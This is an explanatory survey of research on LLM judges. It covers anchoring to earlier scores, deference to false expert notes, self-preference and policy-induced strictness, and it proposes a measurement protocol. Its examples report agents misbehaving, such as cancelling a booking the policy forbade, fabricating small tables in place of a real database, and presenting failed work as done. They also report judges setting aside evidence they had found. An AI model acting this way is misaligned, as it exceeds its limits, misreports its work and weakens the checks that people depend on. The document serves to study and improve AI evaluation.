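The experiments on judges in this section measured only choices between fixed options, so they can't detect whether a judge copies the tone of the text it grades. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant told their judges not to explain their answers, and Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed only "yes" or "no". Zheng and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found that models copy arithmetic errors and the structure of drafts from text they are assessing. It would not be surprising if they copied tone as well, but those findings concern the content of a solution, not its tone.

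## False notes and earlier scores placed beside the work

Researchers have to edit an answer to test the effect of its tone, and the edit can change more than the tone, as it did when an apology looked like a refusal. Two experiments from 2026 avoid this problem by leaving the candidate's work unchanged and putting a false or irrelevant statement next to it, so any consistent change in the verdicts comes from that statement.

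### An earlier score beside an unchanged answer

Developers often have a model revise its work until a judge accepts it, and the judge may see the score from the previous round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that score affects the next one. Numbers people have just seen are known to affect their estimates. In a classic experiment, people who had just seen a wheel of fortune stop at 10 guessed that 25% of African countries were in the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

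GPT-5.2 wrote one answer for each of 20 tasks, which were divided equally between summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

- The judge saw no history.
- The judge saw a note that the answer was a revision.
- The judge saw that note, an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

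Each judge scored each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures. The earlier score was unrelated to the answer's quality, but the judge was not told that.

Calling the mean scores in the three conditions m0, m1 and m2, the total effect splits into two parts:

m2 − m0 = (m1 − m0) + (m2 − m1)

The first part is the effect of calling the answer a revision, and the second is what the earlier score adds. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's mean scores were 5.00, 4.80 and 4.358, which gives:

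−0.642 = −0.200 + (−0.442)

The word "revision" therefore accounts for almost a third of the drop. The score may not account for all of the rest, because the third condition also added the attempt number. Kapetanovic and colleagues picked this example because the effect was large, so the proportions may differ in other examples.

The table shows the total effect for each judge, averaged over the 20 tasks:

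| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in answers passed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
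| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | +4.2 |

Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The two judges whose scores fell most were commercial models, but among the three Llama models, only the smallest one's scores changed much. By task, scores fell by an average of 0.34 on factual questions, 0.32 on summaries and 0.28 on creative writing, but only 0.05 on code reviews.

It is less clear whether the size of the earlier score matters. In the creative writing example, an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect on the first digit of GPT-4.1's score as one of 3.9. But on one of the summaries, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

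These drops show that the history influenced the judges, but they don't show deference, because nobody established what score each answer deserved. The earlier scores were also all below the pass mark, so the experiment didn't test whether a high one would make a judge too generous. And none of the judges was clearly stronger than GPT-5.2, which wrote the answers.

### Wrong labels where the right one is known

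Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a second test on 441 items from a company that checks messaging campaigns. People had already labelled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier built on Llama 3 8B had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

When GPT-4.1 graded the 222 items without the classifier's label, it labeled 48 correctly. When it was shown the classifier's wrong label, it labeled only 25 correctly. The note about a revision did not lower accuracy by itself, since GPT-4.1 labeled 51 correctly with that note and no classifier label.

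The researchers made up a wrong label for each of the 219 items the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these items correctly without seeing the made-up label, and it switched to that label on 17 of them (10%) when shown it. These 17 switches fit the definition of deference, except for any that would have happened by chance.

The 222 items come close to testing the main question, because their wrong labels were real mistakes by a much smaller model. But GPT-4.1 was not the stronger model on this task. Without seeing any labels, it got 215 of the 441 items right (48 plus 167), slightly fewer than the classifier.

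The researchers tried two remedies, telling GPT-4.1 either to analyse the answer step by step or to ignore earlier scores and labels. On one summary, neither reduced the drop in score, which was 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with the step-by-step analysis. With the warning, the size of the earlier score stopped mattering, but the presence of the history still lowered the result.

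On the 219 items, the warning worked much better. The made-up label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% with the ordinary prompt and from 68.0% to 62.6% with step-by-step analysis. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label. Both tests used only GPT-4.1, so they don't show which remedy would suit another judge.

### A judge that can inspect the result

GPT-4.1 could only read what was in its prompt. A false statement might have less influence on a judge that can run commands and look at the result. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on work by AI agents.

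In one example, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. A judge that was shown no note counted the new rows, checked the required fields and compared individual records with the source. It answered "yes", meaning the task was done, with a confidence of 0.99.

In a second run, the judge saw a note saying that a domain expert had verified that the agent definitely did not succeed. The judge again found all 200 rows and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it answered "no" with a confidence of 0.70 and explained, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The two confidence numbers measure how sure the judge was of opposite verdicts, not the quality of the work.

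In the main experiment, four judges graded about 980 pieces of work from five benchmarks. Each judge graded every piece three times without a note, and the majority grade counted as its verdict. It then graded the piece three more times with a note in which an expert confidently stated the opposite verdict. Automatic checks supplied the correct verdict.

The note always contradicted the judge, so it was false when the judge had been right and true when the judge had been wrong. The percentages for changed verdicts below were calculated from the published counts:

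| Judge | Accuracy without note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8% |

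Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and lost the most correct verdicts with it. If the note had appeared only where the judge was right, Opus's accuracy would have fallen to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Four judges within six points of each other in accuracy are too few and too similar to show that stronger judges defer more, but Opus's higher accuracy clearly didn't stop it from deferring to the note.

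All four judges were more likely to change a wrong verdict than a correct one, so their own findings still affected whether they followed the note. They may also have been less confident in the verdicts they got wrong.

Sonnet's low rate calls for some caution because Sonnet 4.6 also produced the work in two of the five benchmarks. On one of them, SWE-bench Verified, the note overturned only 10 of Sonnet's 393 correct verdicts, compared with 146 of Opus's 395. Brown and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have favoured its own work. On the three benchmarks where other models produced the work, the note overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts, 22% of GPT-OSS-120B's, 40% of Opus's and 41% of Qwen3-235B's.

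Even a note saying only that its writer had skimmed the work and thought it might be incomplete overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note in the same setup. Part of that 8% could be ordinary variation between runs, since Brown and colleagues do not report how often three more runs without a note would have changed the verdict.

### False failures and false successes

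On four of the five benchmarks, it was easier to talk a judge into failing good work than into passing bad work:

| Benchmark | The agent's task | Correct passes overturned by a note of failure | Correct fails overturned by a note of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres | Work on a database | 61% | 34% |
| AJ-Bench Deep Search | Answer questions from the web | 53% | 14% |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem | Organise files | 50% | 18% |
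| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work at a command line | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in software | 21% | 36% |

The last column matters more for the main question. An agent that finishes a task usually presents it as done, so a judge that accepted the agent's account would pass bad work rather than fail good work. In this experiment, a large part of the harm comes from failing good work.

SWE-bench Verified is the exception. Brown and colleagues point out that its transcripts often contain passing tests that the agent produced, usually because it had concluded that the bug was fixed. A false note of success therefore agrees with the agent's own account. This might help explain why these notes were so effective, but the researchers also mention that the judges may have seen this widely used benchmark in training.

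### Finding the right evidence and then setting it aside

Three people read 97 cases in which the note had overturned a judge's correct verdict on whether the task was done. In 73% of them, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, as in the database example. In 18% it had investigated less than before, and in 9% it had invented evidence or a requirement.

In a larger set of cases, a panel of language models classified 75% of Opus's cases and 67% of Sonnet's as simple deference. Simple deference was less common in the two open-weight judges, which more often investigated too little or invented something. These shares are rough because the panel agreed with the human majority on 74% of the 97 cases and classified too many cases as invention.

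One case of too little investigation shows how a note can make a judge accept a candidate's framing. An agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it made up tables with 12 rows and analysed those instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note saying that every requirement had been met, the judge made 11 calls and never queried the real tables. It mentioned that the agent seemed to have created its own data, but called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

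More checking did not reliably help. The two Claude judges were more likely to give up a correct verdict when they took more turns, while the two open-weight judges were less likely to. The researchers did not control the number of turns, and harder tasks probably take more of them, so extra checking may not be what hurt the Claude judges.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between checking and deciding when models answer questions themselves. On logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong proposed answers that they had correctly rejected in a separate test where they only had to check them. The researchers also found that the same outside evidence can help a weaker model and harm a stronger one. A stronger model usually answers correctly, so a suggestion has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to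 overturn.

### Warnings that also block good advice

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies, all with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The starting rates differ from Sonnet's overall rates above, and the researchers don't explain why.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to trust earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
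| Guidance drawn from the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| A checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The single line worked best, but it blocked more than half of the useful corrections. In one case, an agent claimed a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from seeing the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. With a note marking the work as a failure, the judge looked for an archived copy of the page, found the film was not there and correctly failed the work.

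Only about a third of the corrections came from better checking of this kind. In another 29%, the judge simply followed a note that happened to be right. The single line and the guidance may work less well in practice, because the researchers knew what kind of note the judge would face when they wrote them.

### When the note comes from someone else

A supposed expert's word is a much better reason to doubt oneself than a weaker model's. To see how much the source matters, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed pieces of work with a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked it to mark the kinds it found. Then they added a note claiming that the work contained all of them. The effect is the share of the previously unmarked kinds that the note led Sonnet to mark, so a judge that fully believed the note would score 100%.

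| Stated source of the note | Remaining errors marked |
|---|---|
| Domain expert | 80% |
| Reviewer | 69% |
| None | 62% |
| Automated checker | 54% |
| Earlier LLM judge | 38% |

A claim from another language model had about half the effect of an expert's. A model's claim about its own work may have even less effect, because the claims from the checker and the LLM judge both arrived in a "note from reviewer", and none came from the agent that did the work.

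The note's position and wording mattered too. The expert's claim had an effect of 77% when it appeared in the judge's instructions, but only 43% when it was added as a turn at the end of the agent's transcript, where a candidate's own claims would appear. In a test of wording, an automated checker's claim had an effect of 62% with the word "definitely" and 22% with "possibly".

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found a larger gap between experts and models, though the models they tested answered questions rather than grading answers. They told four models how nine others had supposedly answered a yes-or-no question about a short passage. When the nine were wrong, the models also gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time if the nine were described as experts and 16.0% of the time if they were described as language models.

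The four models got 10 to 12% of these questions wrong without any outside opinion, so 16.0% overstates the effect of the other models. Nine wrong language models added about 5 percentage points to the error rate, and nine wrong experts added about 25.

Judges also seem to give work less credit when they are told a language model produced it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose between two labeled texts, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, judges chose a text 7 to 45 percentage points more often when it was labeled as written by a human instead of a language model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent judges rate sets of story ideas on a 7-point scale. The average rating was about 4.9 when the ideas were labeled as chosen by the judge itself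 and 4.5 when they were labeled as chosen by another language model, regardless of which had actually chosen them.

Marioriyad and colleagues also found that the judges almost never mentioned these labels in their explanations (0 to 2% of the time). The judge in the database example wrote that it was deferring, but a developer can't count on a judge to disclose this.

All of this suggests that a candidate's bare claim of success would sway a judge less than the expert's note did. But the note gave no reasons, whereas candidates usually explain their work. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, an ordinary justification was enough to make judges pass more wrong answers. A candidate's argument may make up for its lack of an expert's authority, but none of these tests compares the effect of an argument with that of authority.

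### The candidate's own decision

Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, did vary the candidate's decision. The candidates were systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 scored those decisions from 0 to 10. The researchers then reversed the decision shown to the judge and left the evidence unchanged.

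The judges' scores moved by more than 2 points in 53 to 99% of cases, and the stronger judges' scores moved more. A good judge should lower its score when a wrong decision replaces a right one, so these shifts may not be deference. The scores moved in both directions, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal do not claim to have proved a bias.

The judges had trouble with the task. Ravideshik and Kejriwal measured how often a correct decision got a higher score than a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. The results ranged from 0.12 to 0.87 when the judge saw the system's decision. When the same models decided for themselves whether the entries matched, the equivalent figure was 0.93 to 0.95 on biomedical terms. Grading a decision is a different task from making one, so seeing the decision may not explain the whole gap.

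In their main example, one entry is the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* and the other is the whole film series. The system correctly decided that they don't match, but the judge gave that decision 3 out of 10. A language model given the same pair without the system's decision also said that the entries matched. The judge therefore seems to have made its own mistake about the entries and marked down a correct answer because of it.

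## When a stronger judge imposes its own standard

A judge can mark down answers that differ from its own, and it can also apply the rules more strictly or loosely than the developer intended. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) found that a company's policy document made a strong judge reject most of the work that people had approved.

### Grading customer-service agents

Im used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change records in the company's database. A policy document specifies when each change is allowed, so the agent should refuse in some tasks. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini worked through 90 tasks repeatedly, producing 2,160 episodes (complete conversations).

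In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. GPT-4.1-mini, as judge, passed the episode after reading the conversation and the log of the agent's actions. The benchmark's scoring failed it because the final database did not match the answer key.

Im also scored every episode with a simple rule that compares whether the task requires a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

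| | Agent changed the database | Agent made no change |
|---|---|---|
| Task requires a change | Pass | Fail (missed action) |
| Task requires no change | Fail (forbidden change) | Pass (correct refusal) |

The rule involves no language model, so nothing the agent writes can affect its result. But it doesn't check whether the agent made the right change, so an agent that cancels the wrong order passes. Someone also has to record in advance whether each task requires a change. The benchmark includes that information, but a company handling real customers would have to add it for each type of request.

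To find out which scores were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the scores. For each episode, they asked whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. The answer to all three questions was yes in 55 episodes. In another 53, the agent had changed the database wrongly or failed to make a change it should have made, and 11 of those were forbidden changes.

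GPT-4.1-mini was a very lenient judge. It passed at least 10 of the 11 forbidden changes in every version of the test, even when its prompt included the policy. When it judged an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so its leniency was not random.

### The policy made the stronger judge too strict

Im then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, judge the 120 labelled episodes with and without the policy. In the table, "wrong episodes" are the 53 in which the agent mishandled the database. The values of d' and c were calculated from the published counts.

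| Scored by | Policy shown | Correct episodes failed (of 55) | Wrong episodes passed (of 53) | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 4 | 39 | 9 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 3 | 43 | 10 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 11 | 19 | 6 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 40 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Two-fact rule | – | 2 | 29 | 0 | 1.7 | −1.0 |
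| Benchmark's own scoring | – | 9 | 13 | 0 | 1.7 | −0.1 |

With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden change but failed 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes. Sol judged each episode twice, and a split verdict counted as a pass, so it failed each of those 40 both times. Its ability to tell correct episodes from wrong ones, d', barely changed, while its threshold, c, rose by 1.4. The standard errors for d' are about 0.3 to 0.4, so a modest change could have gone undetected, but the shift in the threshold is far too large to be chance.

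Im does not report why Sol failed them. Sol may have read the policy more literally than the annotators did. The annotators at first agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 65% of episodes. Agreement rose to 74% after they decided to count an agent as compliant if its final result complied, even if it had made and corrected a mistake along the way. Sol received the policy but not this criterion, so it might have failed an agent for skipping a required confirmation that the agent later obtained. If so, some of the 40 failures reflect a different standard rather than mistakes about what happened.

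The policy barely changed GPT-4.1's judgments, so it did not make judges strict in general. A weaker judge may make less use of it.

Im counted an episode as a forbidden change only if the agent had changed the database when the task required no change. The two-fact rule checks exactly this, so its perfect record on forbidden changes is less impressive than it looks. It is fairer to compare how often each method agreed with the annotators about whether the agent had handled the request correctly. The rule agreed on about 77% of episodes, Sol without the policy on 74%, and Sol with the policy on 58%. The gap between the first two could easily be chance.

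Im chose the 120 episodes partly based on how the scoring methods had disagreed, so the counts in the table aren't typical error rates. Im was also one of the two annotators, and the other worked at the same company. Sol is probably better at the tasks than the agents it graded, but the experiment doesn't establish that because Sol never attempted them.

### Changes that agents never made

If a judge accepts an agent's account of its own work, it should also pass episodes in which the agent falsely claims to have done something. Im did not count such claims. The closest evidence comes from two shop episodes in which the agent never carried out a customer's legitimate request.

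Both episodes included a safeguard that checked each change before the agent could make it. The safeguard received only a shortened version of the conversation and wrongly rejected the changes. In one episode, it blocked a change to an order. In the other, the agent gave up on a cancellation and a return after three rejections. GPT-4.1-mini passed both episodes.

It isn't clear whether the agent told either customer that it had done the work. The judge may have accepted a false claim or treated a polite ending as good enough. The agent in both episodes was GPT-4.1, so this was also a weaker judge grading a stronger candidate.

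Im cites Advani's study of agents' false successes, which covered 9,876 episodes from the same benchmark. Even the best judge rated a random failed episode as more suspect than a random successful one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### One rule and many rules

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that giving a judge more rules can make it more lenient. In their example, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The model being graded says that it generally is, suggests trying it for a few weeks and doesn't mention seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it judged this answer by a single rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it judged the answer by the whole OpenAI Model Spec, which contains that rule and sets out how OpenAI wants its models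 to behave.

The judges that Liao and colleagues tested were almost always more lenient on a rule when it was part of a larger set, and all of them became less consistent as the set grew. Training the judge and clarifying the rules helped reliably, but asking for structured reasoning did not.

This is consistent with Im's result, because Im compared a policy with no policy, while Liao and colleagues compared one rule with many. A judge may find more violations with a policy than without one, yet apply each rule in it less strictly than it would apply that rule alone.

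A judge also has more chances to find a false violation when a policy has more rules. Suppose a policy has 20 rules, and the judge wrongly finds a violation of each one in 5% of correct episodes. If these mistakes are independent, the judge will fail 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of correct episodes. Nobody has tested whether this explains Sol's verdicts.

### Preferring its own answers

In a pairwise comparison, a judge can impose its own standard by choosing the answer it wrote. Researchers have often found this self-preference to be stronger in more capable models. But more capable models also write better answers, so some of the preference could be deserved. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved from undeserved preference.

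Eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o. The tasks were competition mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs. The judge saw both answers without names and in both orders, and it could declare a tie. Among the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, Chen and colleagues calculated two shares:

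Deserved self-preference = (own answer chosen and correct) ÷ (own answer chosen)

Harmful self-preference = (own answer chosen but wrong) ÷ (own answer wrong)

Stronger models tended to be right more often when they chose their own answers, but they also tended to show more harmful self-preference, which means choosing their own answer when it was wrong and the other model's was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own mathematics answer, it was right about 97% of the time. But when only the other model's answer was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% on the knowledge questions. The link between a model's strength and harmful self-preference was weaker on the programming tasks.

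The two results are consistent because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge's own answer is correct in 95 of 100 pairs. It chooses its own answer in 93 of those pairs, and in 4 of the 5 where it is wrong. Then 96% of its self-preference is justified (93 of 97), although it chooses its own answer in 80% of the cases where it shouldn't. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would hardly notice the four verdicts in which the stronger model overruled a weaker model that was right.

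A judge can show harmful self-preference without favoring its own writing. A commenter on the forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* points out that a judge in effect answers the question again and checks whether the result matches. Two runs of the same model will usually agree more often than two different models will, and the commenter adds that the same would happen if a person graded their own earlier answers. On this account, the judge repeats its mistake and then rejects the correct answer because it doesn't match.

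The comparison between strong and weak judges also has a weakness, because each judge's harmful self-preference is measured on the questions it got wrong itself, and those differ between judges. A strong model's few mistakes may be on problems where the wrong answer is unusually tempting.

Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote longer reasoning before the verdict. In ordinary grading, the judge doesn't write its own answer unless the developer asks for one. Zheng and colleagues had the judge solve the problem first, but this method is only as reliable as the judge's solution.

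In a later study, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of answers that were meant to be equally good, so that any preference would be bias. More capable models were no less biased towards their own answers, and by some measures were more biased. Scoring several aspects of each answer separately reduced the bias by about 31.5% on average.

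Chen and colleagues found that most self-preference in strong models is deserved, and Yang and colleagues tried to remove that deserved part, so the two studies don't conflict. The newer result depends on the paired answers being equally good. The researchers paired them without using human ratings, and a slightly better answer from the stronger model would look like bias.

Another explanation for self-preference, from Tech Times, is that a model tends to favour text it finds predictable, and its own writing is more predictable to it than anyone else's. This could affect a choice between two essays, where there is no correct answer. It is a weaker explanation for why a judge picks the wrong answer to a mathematics problem, because the judge could do that just by repeating the same mistake.

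### Rules, opinions and character

Two judges can agree on what an answer says and still grade it differently. Suppose the grading instructions are to fail any answer that makes a false claim about a certain medicine, and the candidate describes a different medicine by mistake. One judge notes the mistake but passes the answer because it makes no false claim about the right medicine. The other fails it because it doesn't describe the medicine the user asked about.

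The first judge followed the instructions literally, while the second followed their purpose. The first verdict is right if the developer wants to count false claims, and the second is right if the developer wants to know whether the candidate helps users. A more detailed instruction would settle this case but not every other one. A literal judge can also be the stricter of the two, because it will fail a good answer that breaks a formal requirement.

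A judge's own opinions can also influence its verdict. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rate how persuasive arguments were. An assertion with no argument behind it scored 6 or 7 out of 7 if it stated something the model had been trained to believe. The judges often identified an argument as weak but still gave it a high score. Fine-tuning a model on a fictional character could also produce the bias. Similar effects appeared in fact-checking, essay scoring and debate judging.

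A judge like this can seem to defer to a candidate when it only agrees with the candidate's conclusion. If a weak model argues poorly for a conclusion the judge already accepts, the judge will pass the answer, but it would have favoured that conclusion whichever model argued for it.

Developers also train models to have a particular character, meaning a stable set of values and manners. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), a small study posted on a forum, had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores. Judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family, so most of the difference did not come from self-preference. Stories have no answer key, so the study can show that the judges used different standards but not which standard was better.

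Judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik) compared five judges on pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other. On a scale where zero means no preference, Llama and two Gemini models favoured the longer answer by 0.24 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the complete one. A candidate that writes long answers could therefore do well with one judge and badly with another, without either judge making an error about the content.

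Combining judges does not necessarily remove such differences. In *EigenBench* (2025), models grade one another on how well they follow a constitution, which is a written set of values. Grades from higher-scoring models count for more, on the premise that models that follow the constitution better are also better at judging whether others do. If most of the judges read the constitution the same way, this method could give that reading extra weight, even if the constitution's writers did not intend it.

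### How the errors cancel out

A judge is more likely to overrule a candidate when it has reached a firm answer of its own, and more likely to defer when it has no firm answer or when the candidate's argument influences the answer it reaches. GPT-4o did both in earlier experiments. It rejected a correct answer to the problem about two bags of balls, but accepted most of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers after reading the reasoning behind them.

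An average score can hide this completely. Im used the 120 labelled episodes to estimate how often each judge would be wrong across all 2,160. By the annotators' standard, agents handled the request correctly in 56.8% of episodes. The last column in the table follows from that figure and the two kinds of error:

| Judge | Policy shown | Wrongly passed (share of all episodes) | Wrongly failed (share of all episodes) | Success rate the judge would report |
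|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 38.5% | 1.1% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 33.1% | 5.3% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 13.1% | 13.2% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0.0% | 42.0% | 14.8% |

Without the policy, more than a quarter of Sol's verdicts were wrong, but the wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancelled out. The success rate calculated from those verdicts was therefore almost exactly right, and the errors can't be detected from it alone. Some of the wrong passes were probably not due to deference, since Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes when it was given the policy.

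The errors also cancel only for this mix of episodes. Sol passed about 30% of the episodes that agents handled wrongly and failed about 23% of those they handled correctly. If the agents improved to handling 90% of requests correctly and these error rates stayed the same, Sol's grades would put their success rate at only 72%.

The judge's errors can do more damage when two candidates are compared. Suppose that two agents each complete 57 of 100 tasks. The first explains its work fluently, so the judge passes 20 of its failures and fails only 5 of its successes, giving it a score of 72. The second works differently from how the judge would, so the judge passes only 5 of its failures and fails 20 of its successes, giving it a score of 42. The average score is still 57, which matches the true success rate, but the judge has scored two equally capable agents 30 points apart.

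## How to measure deference

Measuring deference takes an experiment designed for the purpose, because an overall success rate can't reveal it. Earlier studies include most of what such an experiment needs. Tu and colleagues used real mistakes but didn't check whether the judges could answer the questions. Cai and colleagues used some questions that the judges could nearly always answer, but paired them with deliberately wrong answers.

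### The test, step by step

1. The judge solves each task alone ten times, with the same reasoning settings it will use for grading.
2. The researcher keeps only the tasks that the judge solved at least nine times.
3. A weaker model attempts those tasks, and the researcher collects one wrong answer per task.
4. The judge sees a task with the bare wrong answer and accepts or rejects it.
5. In a new session, the judge sees the same answer with the candidate's reasoning.
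6. In another new session, it sees the answer with the same reasoning, reworded in a neutral tone.
7. The judge repeats steps 4 to 6 with correct answers from the same candidate.

The sessions have to be separate because an earlier exchange in the context can change a judge's threshold, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri found.

Keeping only the tasks the judge solves removes most, but not all, of the tasks it can't solve reliably. A task the judge solves 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of passing the nine-in-ten rule. Ten fresh attempts at each remaining task would show how often the judge really solves them.

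The neutral rewording has to keep every step, including the mistake, and remove only things like apologies, "I'm certain" and claims to have double-checked. A model can do the rewording, but it might correct the mistake or make the argument clearer, so people should compare a sample with the originals. A paraphrase that keeps the original tone is a useful control. If it changes as many verdicts as the neutral version does, tone is probably not the cause.

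Adding one element at a time shows what each contributes. Kapetanovic and colleagues used this method to separate the effect of the word "revision" from that of the earlier score. If the judge writes out its own solution while grading, tree edit distance can show whether it copied the candidate's structure.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the judge grades 200 wrong answers. It accepts 20 when it sees only the answer, 50 when it also sees the reasoning, and 40 when that reasoning is reworded neutrally. The reasoning raises the false acceptance rate from 10% to 25%, so deference is 15 percentage points. Neutral wording lowers the rate to 20%, so 5 of those points come from the original wording and 10 remain after the rewording.

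The judge also accepts 20 answers given without reasoning to tasks it reliably solves. An answer alone may be enough to sway it, so the 15 points measure only what the reasoning adds.

To see whether chance could explain the increase, the researcher compares the two verdicts on each answer:

| | Accepts with reasoning | Rejects with reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts bare answer | 16 | 4 | 20 |
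| Rejects bare answer | 34 | 146 | 180 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The reasoning left 162 verdicts unchanged, and these say nothing about its direction of influence. Of the 38 that changed, 34 went from reject to accept and 4 from accept to reject. If the reasoning had no effect, random variation between runs would produce about as many changes in each direction, or 19 and 19. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one:

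(34 − 4)² ÷ (34 + 4) = 30² ÷ 38 ≈ 23.7

If the 38 changes were random, the difference between the two directions would have a standard deviation of √38, or about 6.2. The actual difference of 30 is almost five times that, and squaring this ratio gives 23.7. By chance, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and one as large as 23.7 about once in a million times. The 95% interval around the 15 points is about 9 to 21.

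Applying the same test to the 5-point difference from wording requires knowing the individual verdicts. If the judge accepted 14 answers only with the original wording and 4 only with the neutral wording, the statistic would be 10² ÷ 18, or 5.6, and the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If those numbers were 30 and 20, the difference would still be 10 answers, but the statistic would be only 2.0.

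McNemar's test assumes that the 200 pairs of verdicts are independent. Grading each answer ten times would give 2,000 pairs, but they would not be independent because they would come from only 200 answers. The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues produced 4,551 usable judgments from 19 tasks, so they treated the task as the unit when calculating uncertainty. They also left out each task in turn to check that no single task was responsible for the result.

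Repeated runs are still useful for measuring random variation. Chen and colleagues ran every judgment three times, and the verdict differed between runs in about 1% of cases for two Claude Opus models and 16.8% for MiniMax M2.5. A single reversed verdict from a judge as variable as MiniMax M2.5 is therefore very weak evidence of deference.

### Why the test needs correct answers

Correct answers help to show whether the reasoning misled the judge or only made it more lenient. The table continues the invented example with two possible outcomes, each based on 200 wrong and 200 correct answers:

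| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 10% | 80% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| With reasoning, outcome A | 25% | 92% | 2.1 | −0.4 |
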